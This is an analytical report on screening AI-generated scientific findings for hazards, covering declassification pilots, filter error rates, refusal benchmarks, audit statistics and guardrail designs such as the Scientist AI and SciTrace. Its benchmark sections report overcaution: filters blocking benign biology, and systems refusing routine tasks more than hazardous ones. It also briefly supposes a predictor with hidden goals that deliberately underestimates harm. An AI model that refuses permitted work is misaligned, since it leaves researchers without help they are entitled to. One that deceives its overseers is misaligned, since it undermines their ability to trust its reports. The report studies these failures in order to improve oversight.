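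The department also claims in *AI Pilot Results* (2024) that its decisions are now more consistent. That is plausible, since a model gives identical cables identical scores and a tired reviewer may not. Consistency makes mistakes easier to fix, though it doesn't make decisions right. If a model wrongly releases every cable about a certain topic, someone who finds one can search for the others.

Cables were also easier for a model to review because they have standard headers and subject tags, and the department had years of reviewed examples. The department will also have to review its classified email, which reached 12 million messages in 2018 alone, but Stein expected the model to start to fail on emails with several kinds of attachment.

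### An earlier study of cables from the 1970s

Before the department's trial, historians and data scientists had studied how well a program could reproduce officials' judgments. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, trained algorithms on nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their program predicted whether an official had classified a cable when it was written, whereas the department's predicted whether a cable should stay secret 25 years later.

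The researchers tested twelve algorithms and combined the best seven. The words in the message were the most useful clue, but the combined program also used the sender, recipient, subject line and keywords. It found 90% of the classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives, which seems to mean that fewer than 11% of the cables it flagged were unclassified. A program using only the sender and recipient could find 95% of the cables with any kind of restriction, but a third of the cables it flagged were false positives.

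Some of the program's apparent mistakes were arguably correct. Among the cables labeled unclassified that it rated most likely to be classified, Souza and colleagues found hundreds that someone had mislabeled. The text of one, about Japan's sensitivity over US inspection of its nuclear facilities, showed that it had been confidential. Others really had been unclassified, but experts with security clearances said they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One of these recorded what a confidential informant had told US diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. A score based on agreement with the original labels would penalize the program for flagging these cables.

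Other cables were sensitive for reasons that their text didn't reveal. An ordinary travel reservation might be sensitive because the traveler was on a secret mission, and more training on the text wouldn't help a machine recognize this.

The program also performed poorly on cables marked "Limited Official Use", a marking that had no proper definition, and did noticeably better when the researchers left those cables out. A custodian would have the same problem if its reviewers had never agreed on what counts as hazardous.

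The data were missing many of the most sensitive examples. Cables marked secret were more than three times as likely to have lost their electronic text as those marked unclassified or Limited Official Use (22% against 6.5%). A custodian that withholds its most dangerous findings from the training data, which might be a sensible precaution, would create a similar gap.

Souza and colleagues argued that the consistency of the human decisions a program learns from limits its accuracy. They wanted the government to run double-blind tests of how often officials agree with one another, and knew of no controlled experiment that had done so. The department's second check came close to such a test by accident, because the model had learned from earlier reviewers' decisions. The 58.1% agreement therefore partly reflects how much a later group's decisions differed from the earlier reviewers'.

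### Government use of AI review since 2024

The State Department said its model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. In a March 2025 report, the department said it had used machine learning on the 1999 cables during 2024. It still called this a pilot and was exploring whether the model would work on other records.

The National Archives has been more cautious. Its *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, updated in February 2026, lists 14 current or planned uses, none of which decides whether a record should be declassified. Most help people search or describe records. The closest to hazard review is a pilot that looks for personal information in digitized files. MeriTalk reports that nearly 19% of federal agencies were using AI to process information requests in 2025, but Archives officials warned agencies not to let it replace human judgment about what to exempt.

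In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said that AI tools had scanned tens of thousands of documents to help determine whether they should stay secret, including files on the assassinations of John F. and Robert Kennedy. She emphasized how much faster this was, according to Latin Times' *Tulsi Gabbard Fed Potentially Classified Documents Into AI to Determine*, but speed is little evidence of how often the tools made either kind of error.

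Other agencies are using AI to decide what to black out. Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* reports that Customs and Border Protection planned to have Google's tools recommend redactions in 100,000 to 140,000 information requests, with staff reviewing the results. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*, Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center says she expects the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the agency, to redact too much, because agencies already do so and the AI would learn from their past responses. Staff review will help only if reviewers are willing to overrule the AI's recommendations.

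The Pentagon has the most ambitious plan. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-aided tools for classifying and declassifying documents, with a limited version due within 180 days. If the pilot succeeds, it will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

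An Air Force notice about these tools linked the existing manual process to high error rates and frequent overclassification. If that is right, the Pentagon can't judge the tools by how often they agree with past decisions, which is how the State Department tested its model. It will need to test them against some documents that people have reviewed again with unusual care.

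## Rare hazards, false alarms and missed cases

Testing a program against carefully reviewed documents would show how often it is right. A custodian also needs the base rate, the share of findings that are hazardous, to predict how many findings its staff will have to read and how many hazards the program will miss. About 2% of the State Department's 1998 cables had to stay secret. Hazardous findings are probably much rarer, and when hazards are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate program are false.

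### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Suppose a program scores every finding and flags those that look hazardous. People review the flagged findings, and the custodian publishes the rest unread. Three rates describe how well this works:

- Sensitivity is the share of hazardous findings that the program flags.
- Specificity is the share of harmless findings that it leaves unflagged.
- Precision is the share of flagged findings that are in fact hazardous.

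Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the program:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

In the running example, a scientific AI produces 10,000 findings a month. Suppose 50 of them are hazardous, and the program has a 95% chance of classifying each finding correctly, whether it is hazardous or harmless. On average, it flags 47.5 of the hazardous findings and 497.5 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so reviewers receive 545 findings, about 9% of them hazardous. The program misses the other two or three hazardous findings, and the custodian publishes them.

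The table varies the base rate and the specificity, with sensitivity at 95% throughout.

| Hazards among 10,000 findings | Specificity | Findings flagged | Precision | Hazards released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 95% | 545 | 9% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 95% | 505 | 0.9% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 99% | 147 | 32% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 99% | 105 | 4.5% | 0.25 |

The custodian's 20 reviewers can clear 350 findings a month. In the first row, the program cuts their reading by almost 95%, but their backlog still grows by 195 findings a month. At 99% specificity, they can read everything it flags in less than half their time. Raising the sensitivity to 99% instead would add two flags a month and cut the number of hazards released from 2.5 to 0.5. Sensitivity therefore determines how many hazards are released but has little effect on the workload, which depends almost entirely on specificity.

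In the second row, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A reviewer who clears 17 or 18 flagged findings a month would see a real hazard about twice a year, and by then might well have got into the habit of clearing everything.

AI companies face the same problem when they measure their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 per 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy, and warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behavior. A labeling program with 99.9% specificity would wrongly label about 100 turns per 100,000 as violations, more than eleven times the estimated number of real ones.

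### Moving the threshold

Lowering the score at which the program flags a finding (its threshold) catches more hazards but raises more false alarms, as with the State Department's cutoffs for cables. The number of extra false alarms for each extra hazard caught depends on how well the scores separate hazardous findings from the rest.

The next table assumes that the scores of harmless and hazardous findings follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 95% rates above. Only the threshold changes from row to row, and 50 of the 10,000 findings are hazardous throughout.

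| Specificity | Sensitivity | Findings flagged | Hazards released per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64% | 99.8% | 3,650 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 98% | 1,044 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 95% | 545 | 2.5 |
| 97% | 92% | 345 | 4 |
| 99% | 83% | 141 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 58% | 39 | 21 |

Twenty reviewers can just keep up with the flags in the 97% row, but the custodian would still release four hazards a month. To release only one a year, as in the first row, the custodian would need about 209 reviewers. The threshold should depend on how much worse it is to release a hazard than to withhold a safe finding, but an overloaded custodian will be tempted to raise it until the reviewers can keep up with the flags.

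The number of items a real filter flags can depend just as much on how broad its criteria are. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, used keyword lists to remove risky papers from a collection of coronavirus research. The narrowest list removed 0.46% of the papers and the broadest removed 70.40%. At those rates, 10,000 findings would produce 46 flags with the narrowest list and 7,040 with the broadest.

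The 99% row also shows that false alarms can fall without the screening getting better. It has about as many flags as the 99% case in the first table but more than three times as many released hazards, because the custodian has only moved the threshold. Getting 147 flags and only 2.5 released hazards requires a better program. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in both respects, handling unsafe requests more safely and refusing fewer harmless ones. That claim covers harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show how well Astra would recognize a dangerous scientific result.

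### How rare are hazards?

The figures of 50 and 5 hazards are assumptions, since nobody has measured the base rate for AI-generated findings. But patent offices and scientific journals have screened large numbers of technical documents for danger, and their records give some idea of the range.

#### Patents

The US patent office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal year 2025, 2% more than the year before (USPTO, 2026). The office must impose a secrecy order if the head of an interested government agency thinks that publishing an invention would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

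The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 356 new secrecy orders for fiscal year 2024, or about one for every 1,300 patent applications. There were 45 in fiscal year 2020, or about one for every 10,000 applications if the number of applications was similar.

Agencies probably changed what they looked for or how hard they looked, since inventions surely didn't become eight times as dangerous in four years. Orders sponsored by the Navy rose from 33 to 168, and those sponsored by the Air Force rose from 4 to 113.

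An order also records an official's decision, and officials may raise false alarms or miss hazards. Outsiders can't check these decisions because the government has not released its criteria (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). Agencies also seldom revisit their decisions. They rescinded 40 orders in fiscal year 2024, and 6,471 were in effect at the end of that year.

These figures are hard to apply to scientific findings, mainly because most of the affected inventions seem to have military uses. None of the 356 orders in fiscal year 2024 applied to a private inventor, so the government probably already had some connection with most of these inventions and knew which ones to look at. A custodian's reviewers would not have that advance knowledge. Inventions whose owners prefer to keep them secret also never enter the patent system, because patents grant exclusive rights in exchange for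 publication.

#### Journals

In 2003, 32 journal editors, mostly American, agreed to consider rejecting or modifying papers whose potential for harm outweighed their benefit. They have rarely found such papers. Of 16,000 manuscripts sampled from later submissions to the American Society for Microbiology, only three received an extra biosecurity review (Rappert 2014, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*). The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions from 2005 to 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none for that reason.

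*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the microbiology society screens manuscripts. A program searches each one for worrying keywords, and people go through a set of questions about it. Flagged manuscripts go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former members of the government's biosecurity advisory board. As of 2023, the society's journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns.

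Many other journals seem to barely check papers for hazards. David Resnik and colleagues at a US health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. Only 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers, according to *One Study, Two Paths*. One editor had reviewed such papers but had never heard the term "dual use".

The lack of rejections is even weaker evidence that the papers were harmless. Since 1985, US policy has recognized only two options for fundamental research, open publication and classification. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that editors have almost always published in full because they can't easily redact a paper under that policy, and classifying work done in an open laboratory is impractical. In 2011 the biosecurity advisory board did recommend removing details from two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread through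 the air between ferrets, but an international meeting convened by the World Health Organization then favored publishing them in full.

Journals also receive only what scientists choose to study and submit, and some scientists will have avoided dangerous projects or withheld the results. A scientific AI works through whatever questions it gets, so the share of hazardous findings could be higher in its output than in journal submissions.

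#### A program reads the preprints

A much higher figure comes from a program that screened biology preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints for names of dangerous agents, techniques and policy terms, and found 2,361 matches. The AI model GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent matches from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, and 232 of them averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion. If the rest of the 2,361 were similar, the program would have flagged about 550 papers, or one in 96 of the preprints searched.

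The table scales each of these rates to 10,000 items.

| Screening | Items screened | Picked out | Per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patent secrecy orders, 2024 | about 466,000 | 356 | 8 |
| Microbiology society journals, after 2003 | 16,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Nature group, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 4 |
| Biology preprints, 2024 to 2025, by program | 52,713 | about 550 | 104 |

The program picked out papers at roughly 27 times the rate that Nature's editors did. It may have been too strict, or the editors too lax, and the two sets of papers were also about 20 years apart. Sharma and colleagues had no large-scale human review to settle the question. They stress that a flag means only that sensitive-looking information is present.

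The scores were also unstable. GPT-4.1 scored each paper three times, and on all 17 criteria its scores agreed too little to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. On the same set of papers, GPT-4.1's average score was 1.16 and a second model's was 0.19. A custodian who switched from GPT-4.1 to the second model without changing the threshold could see the apparent base rate fall sharply.

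### Error rates of filters already in use

AI companies run hazard filters on a huge scale, but mostly to screen users' questions and chatbots' answers. In 2025, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to develop a classifier that separates questions about building nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear science. In a preliminary test, it caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms. The test used just over 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic has since used the classifier on real conversations and said that early data suggested it worked well, but gave no error rate.

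Biology has been harder. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company feared misuse could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

Scientists noticed the false alarms at once. Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the other model, Silicon Canals reported. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello'*. Some false alarms may occur because the filter also checks files and search results that the model reads, so it can block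 a user for words someone else wrote.

In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85%. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no figure for how many the filter misses. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from a better filter and how much from a higher threshold. Fable 5 still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

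OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite error more often. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. The test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts written by experts, including 249 on the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should refuse no matter who asks. A program with Sol's rates would flag only about 133 of the 10,000 findings in the running example, a light monthly workload for the reviewers, but it would release 17 of the 50 hazards.

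Models that refuse similar shares of dangerous prompts can differ widely in how often they refuse harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of three prompts that frame the same kind of task at different levels of risk. Nine models refused at least 95% of a separate set of clearly dangerous prompts. According to the benchmark's online results, those nine refused between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of harmless prompts. At 95% sensitivity, Grok 4.20's rate would give the custodian about 346 flags a month, and Kimi K2.6's about 9,100.

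The most discouraging results come from tasks that use real biological data. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that can be identified as a toxin only from the attached file. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones.

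Nearly every system refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. If a custodian's program flagged findings in the same way, the flagged findings would contain a smaller share of hazards than the rest, so the custodian would do better to pick findings for review at random.

Wintermute and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by putting words like "pathogen" in many of the routine tasks and keeping them out of the hazardous ones. The filters would surely do better on a normal mix of findings, most of which have nothing to do with disease. Co-author Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer, has a stake in the debate. LatchBio, a company that helped write the benchmark, quotes him describing his daily experience using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration."

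#### Requests are not findings

None of these filters is used to decide whether to publish a scientific result. Findings from a custodian's own AI should be easier to screen than user requests, because the AI normally has no reason to disguise them, while a user with bad intentions can disguise a request and try again when the filter blocks it.

A chatbot company can tolerate more missed cases than a reviewer of scientific findings can. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of its biology safeguards, because an attacker would probably need repeated help with many steps and would run into refusals along the way. A published finding may contain all the steps, and readers can return to it as often as they like.

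False alarms are also much easier to find in a chatbot than among withheld findings. Users who can't get an answer about cancer complain the same day, and Anthropic changed its filter within about two months.

### What an audit can prove

The custodian can look for missed hazards by having people review a sample of the findings that the program released. Finding none in the sample is some reassurance, and a larger sample gives more.

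Let m be the share of released findings that are hazardous, and n the number that people check. The chance that all n are harmless is

(1 − m)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−mn) when m is small

This chance falls to 5% when mn is about 3. So if people check n findings and find no hazards, they can be 95% confident only that m is below about 3/n. Checking 300 findings lowers the limit to 1%, and checking 3,000 lowers it to 0.1%.

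To show that fewer than one released finding in 10,000 is hazardous, people would have to review about 30,000 of them and find no hazards. This would take the 20 reviewers just over seven years, even if they did nothing else, and cost $24 million at the earlier price of $800 a review. If they found one hazard, they would need about 47,000 reviews in total to support the same claim.

Even then the claim would be modest, because a program that flags 545 of 10,000 findings a month releases the other 9,455, and a rate of one dangerous finding per 10,000 released still allows about one dangerous release a month. The custodian would also almost certainly have replaced the program several times in seven years, so the early results would be poor evidence about the current version.

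Small audits can still catch a program that has stopped working. If the program flagged findings at random, about one released finding in 200 would be hazardous. In two months of auditing, the reviewers could expect to find three or four hazards, and would have only a 3% chance of finding none. The 95% program is much harder to assess. About one in 3,800 of the findings it releases is hazardous, so even if the whole staff did nothing but audit, they would find a missed hazard about once every 11 months. In that time the program would have released about 27 hazards.

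The 3/n limit also applies to tests of filters. Anthropic reports an overall accuracy of 96.2% for the nuclear classifier, which fits the other two figures only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were weapons questions, leaving about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with a true rate of almost 4%. In the running example, that rate would mean about 370 false alarms a month, more than the reviewers could read. Weidener and colleagues compared models on only 15 dangerous prompts, so a model that refused all 15 could still miss up to 18% of similar prompts.

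Sharma and colleagues ran into the same limit when they checked for missed cases. They scored 500 of the preprints that their keyword search had excluded, and the average score was close to zero. But even if none of the 500 was hazardous, up to 0.6% of the excluded preprints, or about 300, could be.

#### Planting known hazards

A custodian can measure sensitivity with far fewer reviews by planting known hazards among the findings and counting how many the program flags. If it flags all of 60 planted hazards, its sensitivity is probably above 95%, and flagging all of 300 would suggest a sensitivity above 99%. Benchmarks like BioTIER work similarly.

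However, the result applies only to hazards that resemble the planted ones, and experts can plant only what they already know to be dangerous. The custodian would also have to create or collect a few hundred dangerous findings and keep them secure. Wintermute and colleagues restrict access to their full set of tasks for similar reasons.

An ordinary audit covers what the AI actually produced, but it relies on the auditors to recognize hazards. If they wrongly called 1% of harmless findings hazardous, 30,000 reviews would produce about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to rule those out before anyone could tell whether the program had missed a real hazard.

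### When one miss outweighs all the others

Sensitivity counts every missed hazard equally, but some hazards could do far more harm than others. Suppose that releasing any one of 49 of the month's 50 hazards would do 20 times as much harm as wrongly withholding a harmless finding. Releasing the fiftieth would help someone start a pandemic and do a million times as much harm as wrongly withholding a harmless finding.

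One program has 95% sensitivity and misses hazards at random, so its expected loss is 5% of the total, or about 50,000. Another program always catches the pandemic finding but misses ten of the milder hazards, which gives it a sensitivity of only 80% and a loss of 200. The second program misses four times as many hazards, but its loss is about 250 times smaller, so a custodian who compared the two by sensitivity would choose the wrong one.

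The chance of missing a rare hazard also grows over time. If one such finding arrived each year and the program had a 5% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one would be released within ten years would be about 40%. An audit sample of practical size would not reveal this risk, because only ten of the 1.2 million findings would be of this kind.

The argument can go too far. If any finding might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, the argument supports withholding everything, which would make the AI useless. Releasing a finding also doesn't lead directly to an attack. Wintermute and colleagues point out that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, institutions oversee dangerous experiments, and weapons are hard to make in practice. If those barriers stopped 999 attempts in 1,000, the pandemic finding's expected harm would fall from a million to 1,000. The first program's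 loss would fall to about 100, and that program would then be the better of the two.

So the choice of program can depend on how well the barriers outside the custodian's control work, which nobody knows precisely. An average error rate is still useful for planning the reviewers' workload and limiting the milder hazards. For the worst hazards, the custodian has to decide mostly without statistics, as Anthropic did when it blocked nearly all of biology.

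Restricting access is one way to reduce the harm from such a decision. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would treat certain infectious-disease data like sensitive health records. If vetted scientists could still read the findings that a program flagged, a false alarm would do less harm to science, and the custodian could set a lower threshold for flagging in the fields where a miss would be worst.

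## What automated review misses in new science

Most of the error rates in the last section came from tests on known hazards. A scientific AI is supposed to find things nobody knew, so a review program that does well on those tests may still do badly on the AI's output. The program may repeat mistakes it learned in training, fail to recognize a new kind of hazard, or miss the same things as the AI that produced the findings. It also usually judges findings one at a time.

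### Learning the reviewers' mistakes

A program trained on reviewers' past decisions copies their judgment. If the reviewers withheld too much, the program will too, and a test against the same reviewers' decisions will count each copied mistake as correct.

A custodian who chooses a program by how often it agrees with reviewers may pick the worse one. Suppose reviewers judged 1,000 findings and withheld 100, of which only 20 were hazardous. A program that reproduces their decisions exactly scores 100% agreement but withholds 80 harmless findings. A better program withholds only the 20 hazardous ones and scores 92%. Copying reviewers can also make a program release too much. Agencies in the 1990s released unmarked nuclear data, and a program trained on their decisions would have learned to do the same.

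A program trained on reviewers' decisions can be more accurate than the reviewers if their mistakes are random. If tired reviewers withhold one harmless finding in ten at random, the withheld findings have nothing in common, so the program still learns that reviewers usually publish findings like them. That may be how the program that Souza and colleagues trained on 1970s cables could flag sensitive ones that officials had mislabeled. But a program will learn mistakes that reviewers make consistently. CIA reviewers withdrew records for containing the word "intelligence", and a program could easily learn that rule. Much overclassification is probably consistent, since the same incentives push all reviewers toward it.

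A custodian could test for this by having a new panel judge several hundred withheld findings without seeing the earlier decisions. If the program also withholds most of the findings that the panel would publish, it has learned the reviewers' excess caution. The custodian should also be careful when retraining the program, because including decisions it made alone in the new training data would teach it to repeat its mistakes.

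### Estimating harm directly

A program could instead estimate how much harm a finding would do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for the Scientist AI that works this way. The system's Predictor, which estimates probabilities, would treat most of what people write as evidence about the writer. A past decision would enter the training data as "reviewer A marked finding B hazardous", which leaves open whether B is hazardous. The Predictor could then attribute the decision to the reviewer's caution, if it had other evidence about which findings are dangerous.

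Applied to findings, the guardrail would work like this:

1. People describe a harm in ordinary language, such as "someone uses this AI's findings to start an epidemic within ten years".
2. The Predictor estimates the probability of that harm if the custodian publishes the finding, and again if the custodian withholds it.
3. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first.
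4. If the difference reaches a threshold, α, the guardrail withholds the finding.

The log-odds of a probability p are

ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

If publication would raise the risk from 0.1% to 0.11%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.095, so a guardrail with a threshold α of 0.05 would withhold the finding. The log-odds would rise by almost the same amount if the risk went from 1% to 1.1%, although publication would then add ten times as much risk. To limit the added risk, a custodian would therefore need a lower threshold when the existing risk was higher.

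Small increases can also add up. If 10,000 findings in a month each raise the log-odds of the harm by 0.001, far below the threshold, and the effects accumulate, the odds become about 22,000 times higher, so odds of one in a million would become roughly one in 45. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total increase over a whole deployment, but the guardrail applies only the threshold for single answers. They assume in their safety argument that a perfectly accurate Predictor behind this guardrail would stay within the total limit. To guarantee this for 10,000 findings and a total limit of 0.1, the custodian would need to set α at 0.00001.

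#### What calibration would require

No one could verify probability estimates as fine as one in 1,000. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. To check the predictor's estimates of one in 1,000, the custodian would need thousands of findings with that estimate and would need to know which ones led to harm. It could never know this for findings it withheld, and seldom for those it published. It could compare the estimates with expert judgments instead, but then the experts' mistakes would again count as correct answers.

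Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, the Predictor will rarely be confidently wrong about the questions it receives. That helps less when hazards are also rare. If the Predictor reviewed 10,000 findings a month and were confidently wrong about one in 1,000, it would make ten such mistakes a month. In a month with five hazards, those mistakes could include all five.

#### What LawZero has shown

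The work LawZero announced in July 2026 is a formal argument that rests on assumptions, plus proposed experiments to test them. The paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that rewrites raw text as statements about who claimed what.

The argument also addresses a different danger from the one a hazard reviewer faces, namely a Predictor with hidden goals. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm either many times in a coordinated way or by a very large amount. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes caused by too little data. They also leave open whether the training data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. Even if the theorem holds, one honest mistake by a reviewer could lead the custodian to publish a recipe for a weapon.

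### Hazards with no precedent

In January 1939 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, evidence that they had split the atom. A program trained on the hazards known in 1938, such as explosives and poison gas, would probably not have flagged a paper about the chemistry of barium, or even marked it as uncertain. A finding gets an uncertain score when it partly resembles earlier hazards, and this one resembled ordinary chemistry.

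Human reviewers would probably have cleared that first paper too. But within weeks, physicists saw that a weapon might be possible. Leo Szilard soon asked colleagues to keep related results secret, though a group in Paris published anyway. A program trained on old decisions would have kept clearing such papers until someone retrained it.

One remedy is to send human reviewers every finding that looks unlike the training data, but frontier science could produce many of these. If only 5% of the 10,000 findings qualified, reviewers would receive 500 a month, more than the 350 they can clear. The method would also miss dangerous results that look ordinary, as the barium paper did.

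A more promising approach is to reason about how a finding could cause harm. The Scientist AI would have an Explainer to propose statements that might bear on a question and a Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to be true. For the barium paper, a useful statement would have been "splitting uranium releases more neutrons", which would make a chain reaction possible. A system that proposed this statement and worked out its consequences could have identified the hazard without having seen one like it.

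Bengio and colleagues accept that a Predictor with limited training may be overconfident on some rare questions. They compare this to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions. Much of a scientific AI's work would involve such conditions.

Experiments could correct the estimates, but they are slow and expensive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of generating hypotheses is approaching zero while physical testing remains costly. Most predicted hazards would therefore go untested, even where testing was safe, and the program would have few confirmed examples to learn from.

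A custodian can roughly gauge the problem by removing a whole category of hazards, such as toxins, from the program's training examples and counting how many hazards of that kind it still flags. The result will probably be too optimistic if the program is built on a general language model, because that model's original training text will have included material on toxins.

### Findings that are dangerous together

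Even a program that correctly judged each finding in isolation would miss dangerous combinations. A month's 10,000 findings form about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. At one minute a pair, the custodian's 20 reviewers would need almost 25 years to check one month's pairs. A program could score every pair, but if it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless pairs, the reviewers would have about 5,000 false alarms to check.

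#### Compilation and the mosaic

Secrecy law accounts for what pieces of information can reveal in combination. President Obama's 2009 classification order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a relationship that the separate items do not and that meets the standard for secrecy. The "mosaic" argument goes further and supports withholding a single harmless item because an adversary might combine it with others. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that took part in its research because they might help someone identify individual researchers.

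The legal scholar David Pozen criticized the mosaic argument in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, partly because outsiders can rarely disprove it. They can't see the other pieces, and with enough imagination any fact could be part of something dangerous. A custodian who accepted the argument in this form could withhold all 10,000 findings.

A stricter rule would require reviewers to name the other pieces and explain what someone could do with the whole set but not with any part of it. A second reviewer could then check the claim. The custodian would also need to withhold only enough to break the combination. If one finding appears in 20 dangerous pairs, withholding it breaks all 20, while withholding both members of every pair would keep back 21 findings.

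Even a specific claim that a combination of facts is dangerous may not keep that combination secret. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, said he had used no classified sources. The government argued that the article would be dangerous even if some of its pieces were public. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

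#### Checking each finding against the record

The custodian could avoid examining 50 million pairs by publishing findings one at a time and asking whether each would be dangerous alongside everything already public. It would then review the second finding in a dangerous pair after publishing the first, so 10,000 checks would be enough. But each check would be much harder, because the reviewer would have to search all the earlier findings and the rest of the scientific literature for anything that would make the new finding dangerous. The custodian might also have to withhold a valuable finding because it had already published a trivial one.

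The Scientist AI's guardrail could work this way, since the information it receives about each decision can include past answers. But Bengio wants the AI to have no memory of its own, to help keep it non-agentic. Unless the custodian supplies the record of earlier releases, the guardrail will judge each finding in isolation.

### SciTrace: checking a sequence of steps

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a check on combinations, but on the steps of a single research project rather than on finished findings. It added two safeguards to SafeScientist, an AI system that proposes an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. SafeScientist already had safety filters, but each worked without access to the others' results.

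The first safeguard is a running record of warnings, so that a concern about the original idea reaches the later stages. The second is a verifier that examines each tool call, such as a database search or a simulation, together with all the earlier calls before the agent can carry it out. The verifier adds up a risk score:

- 0.4 if the research request looks harmful
- 0.4 if the sequence of calls looks dangerous
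- up to 0.2 if the call itself looks unsafe

It blocks calls that score above 0.5 and steers the agent toward a safer alternative when a call scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Under these weights, a call that looks unsafe in itself but raises no other warning scores only 0.2 and goes ahead.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested the system on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks about risky tool use, across six scientific fields. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the four models they used.

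| System | Safe tool calls | Rejection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SafeScientist | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| With the record of warnings | 79.2% | 89.5% |
| With the verifier | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| With both | 92.5% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement in tool safety came from the verifier. Across the four models, the full system raised the share of safe tool calls by an average of 14.3 percentage points.

The most relevant result for a custodian comes from 80 tasks where SafeScientist had approved every call but another model, GPT-4o, rated the whole sequence unsafe. The verifier intervened in 63 of them (79%), so a check that considers earlier steps can catch many dangers that a step-by-step check misses.

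Those sequences were short, however, averaging 3.5 calls and never exceeding seven, while a custodian would have to compare each finding with thousands of others. The benchmark also consists of risky tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the verifier would interrupt harmless research. In an informal check of 60 tasks, the scores GPT-4o gave as judge correlated with human ratings at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry but only 0.62 in physics and materials science.

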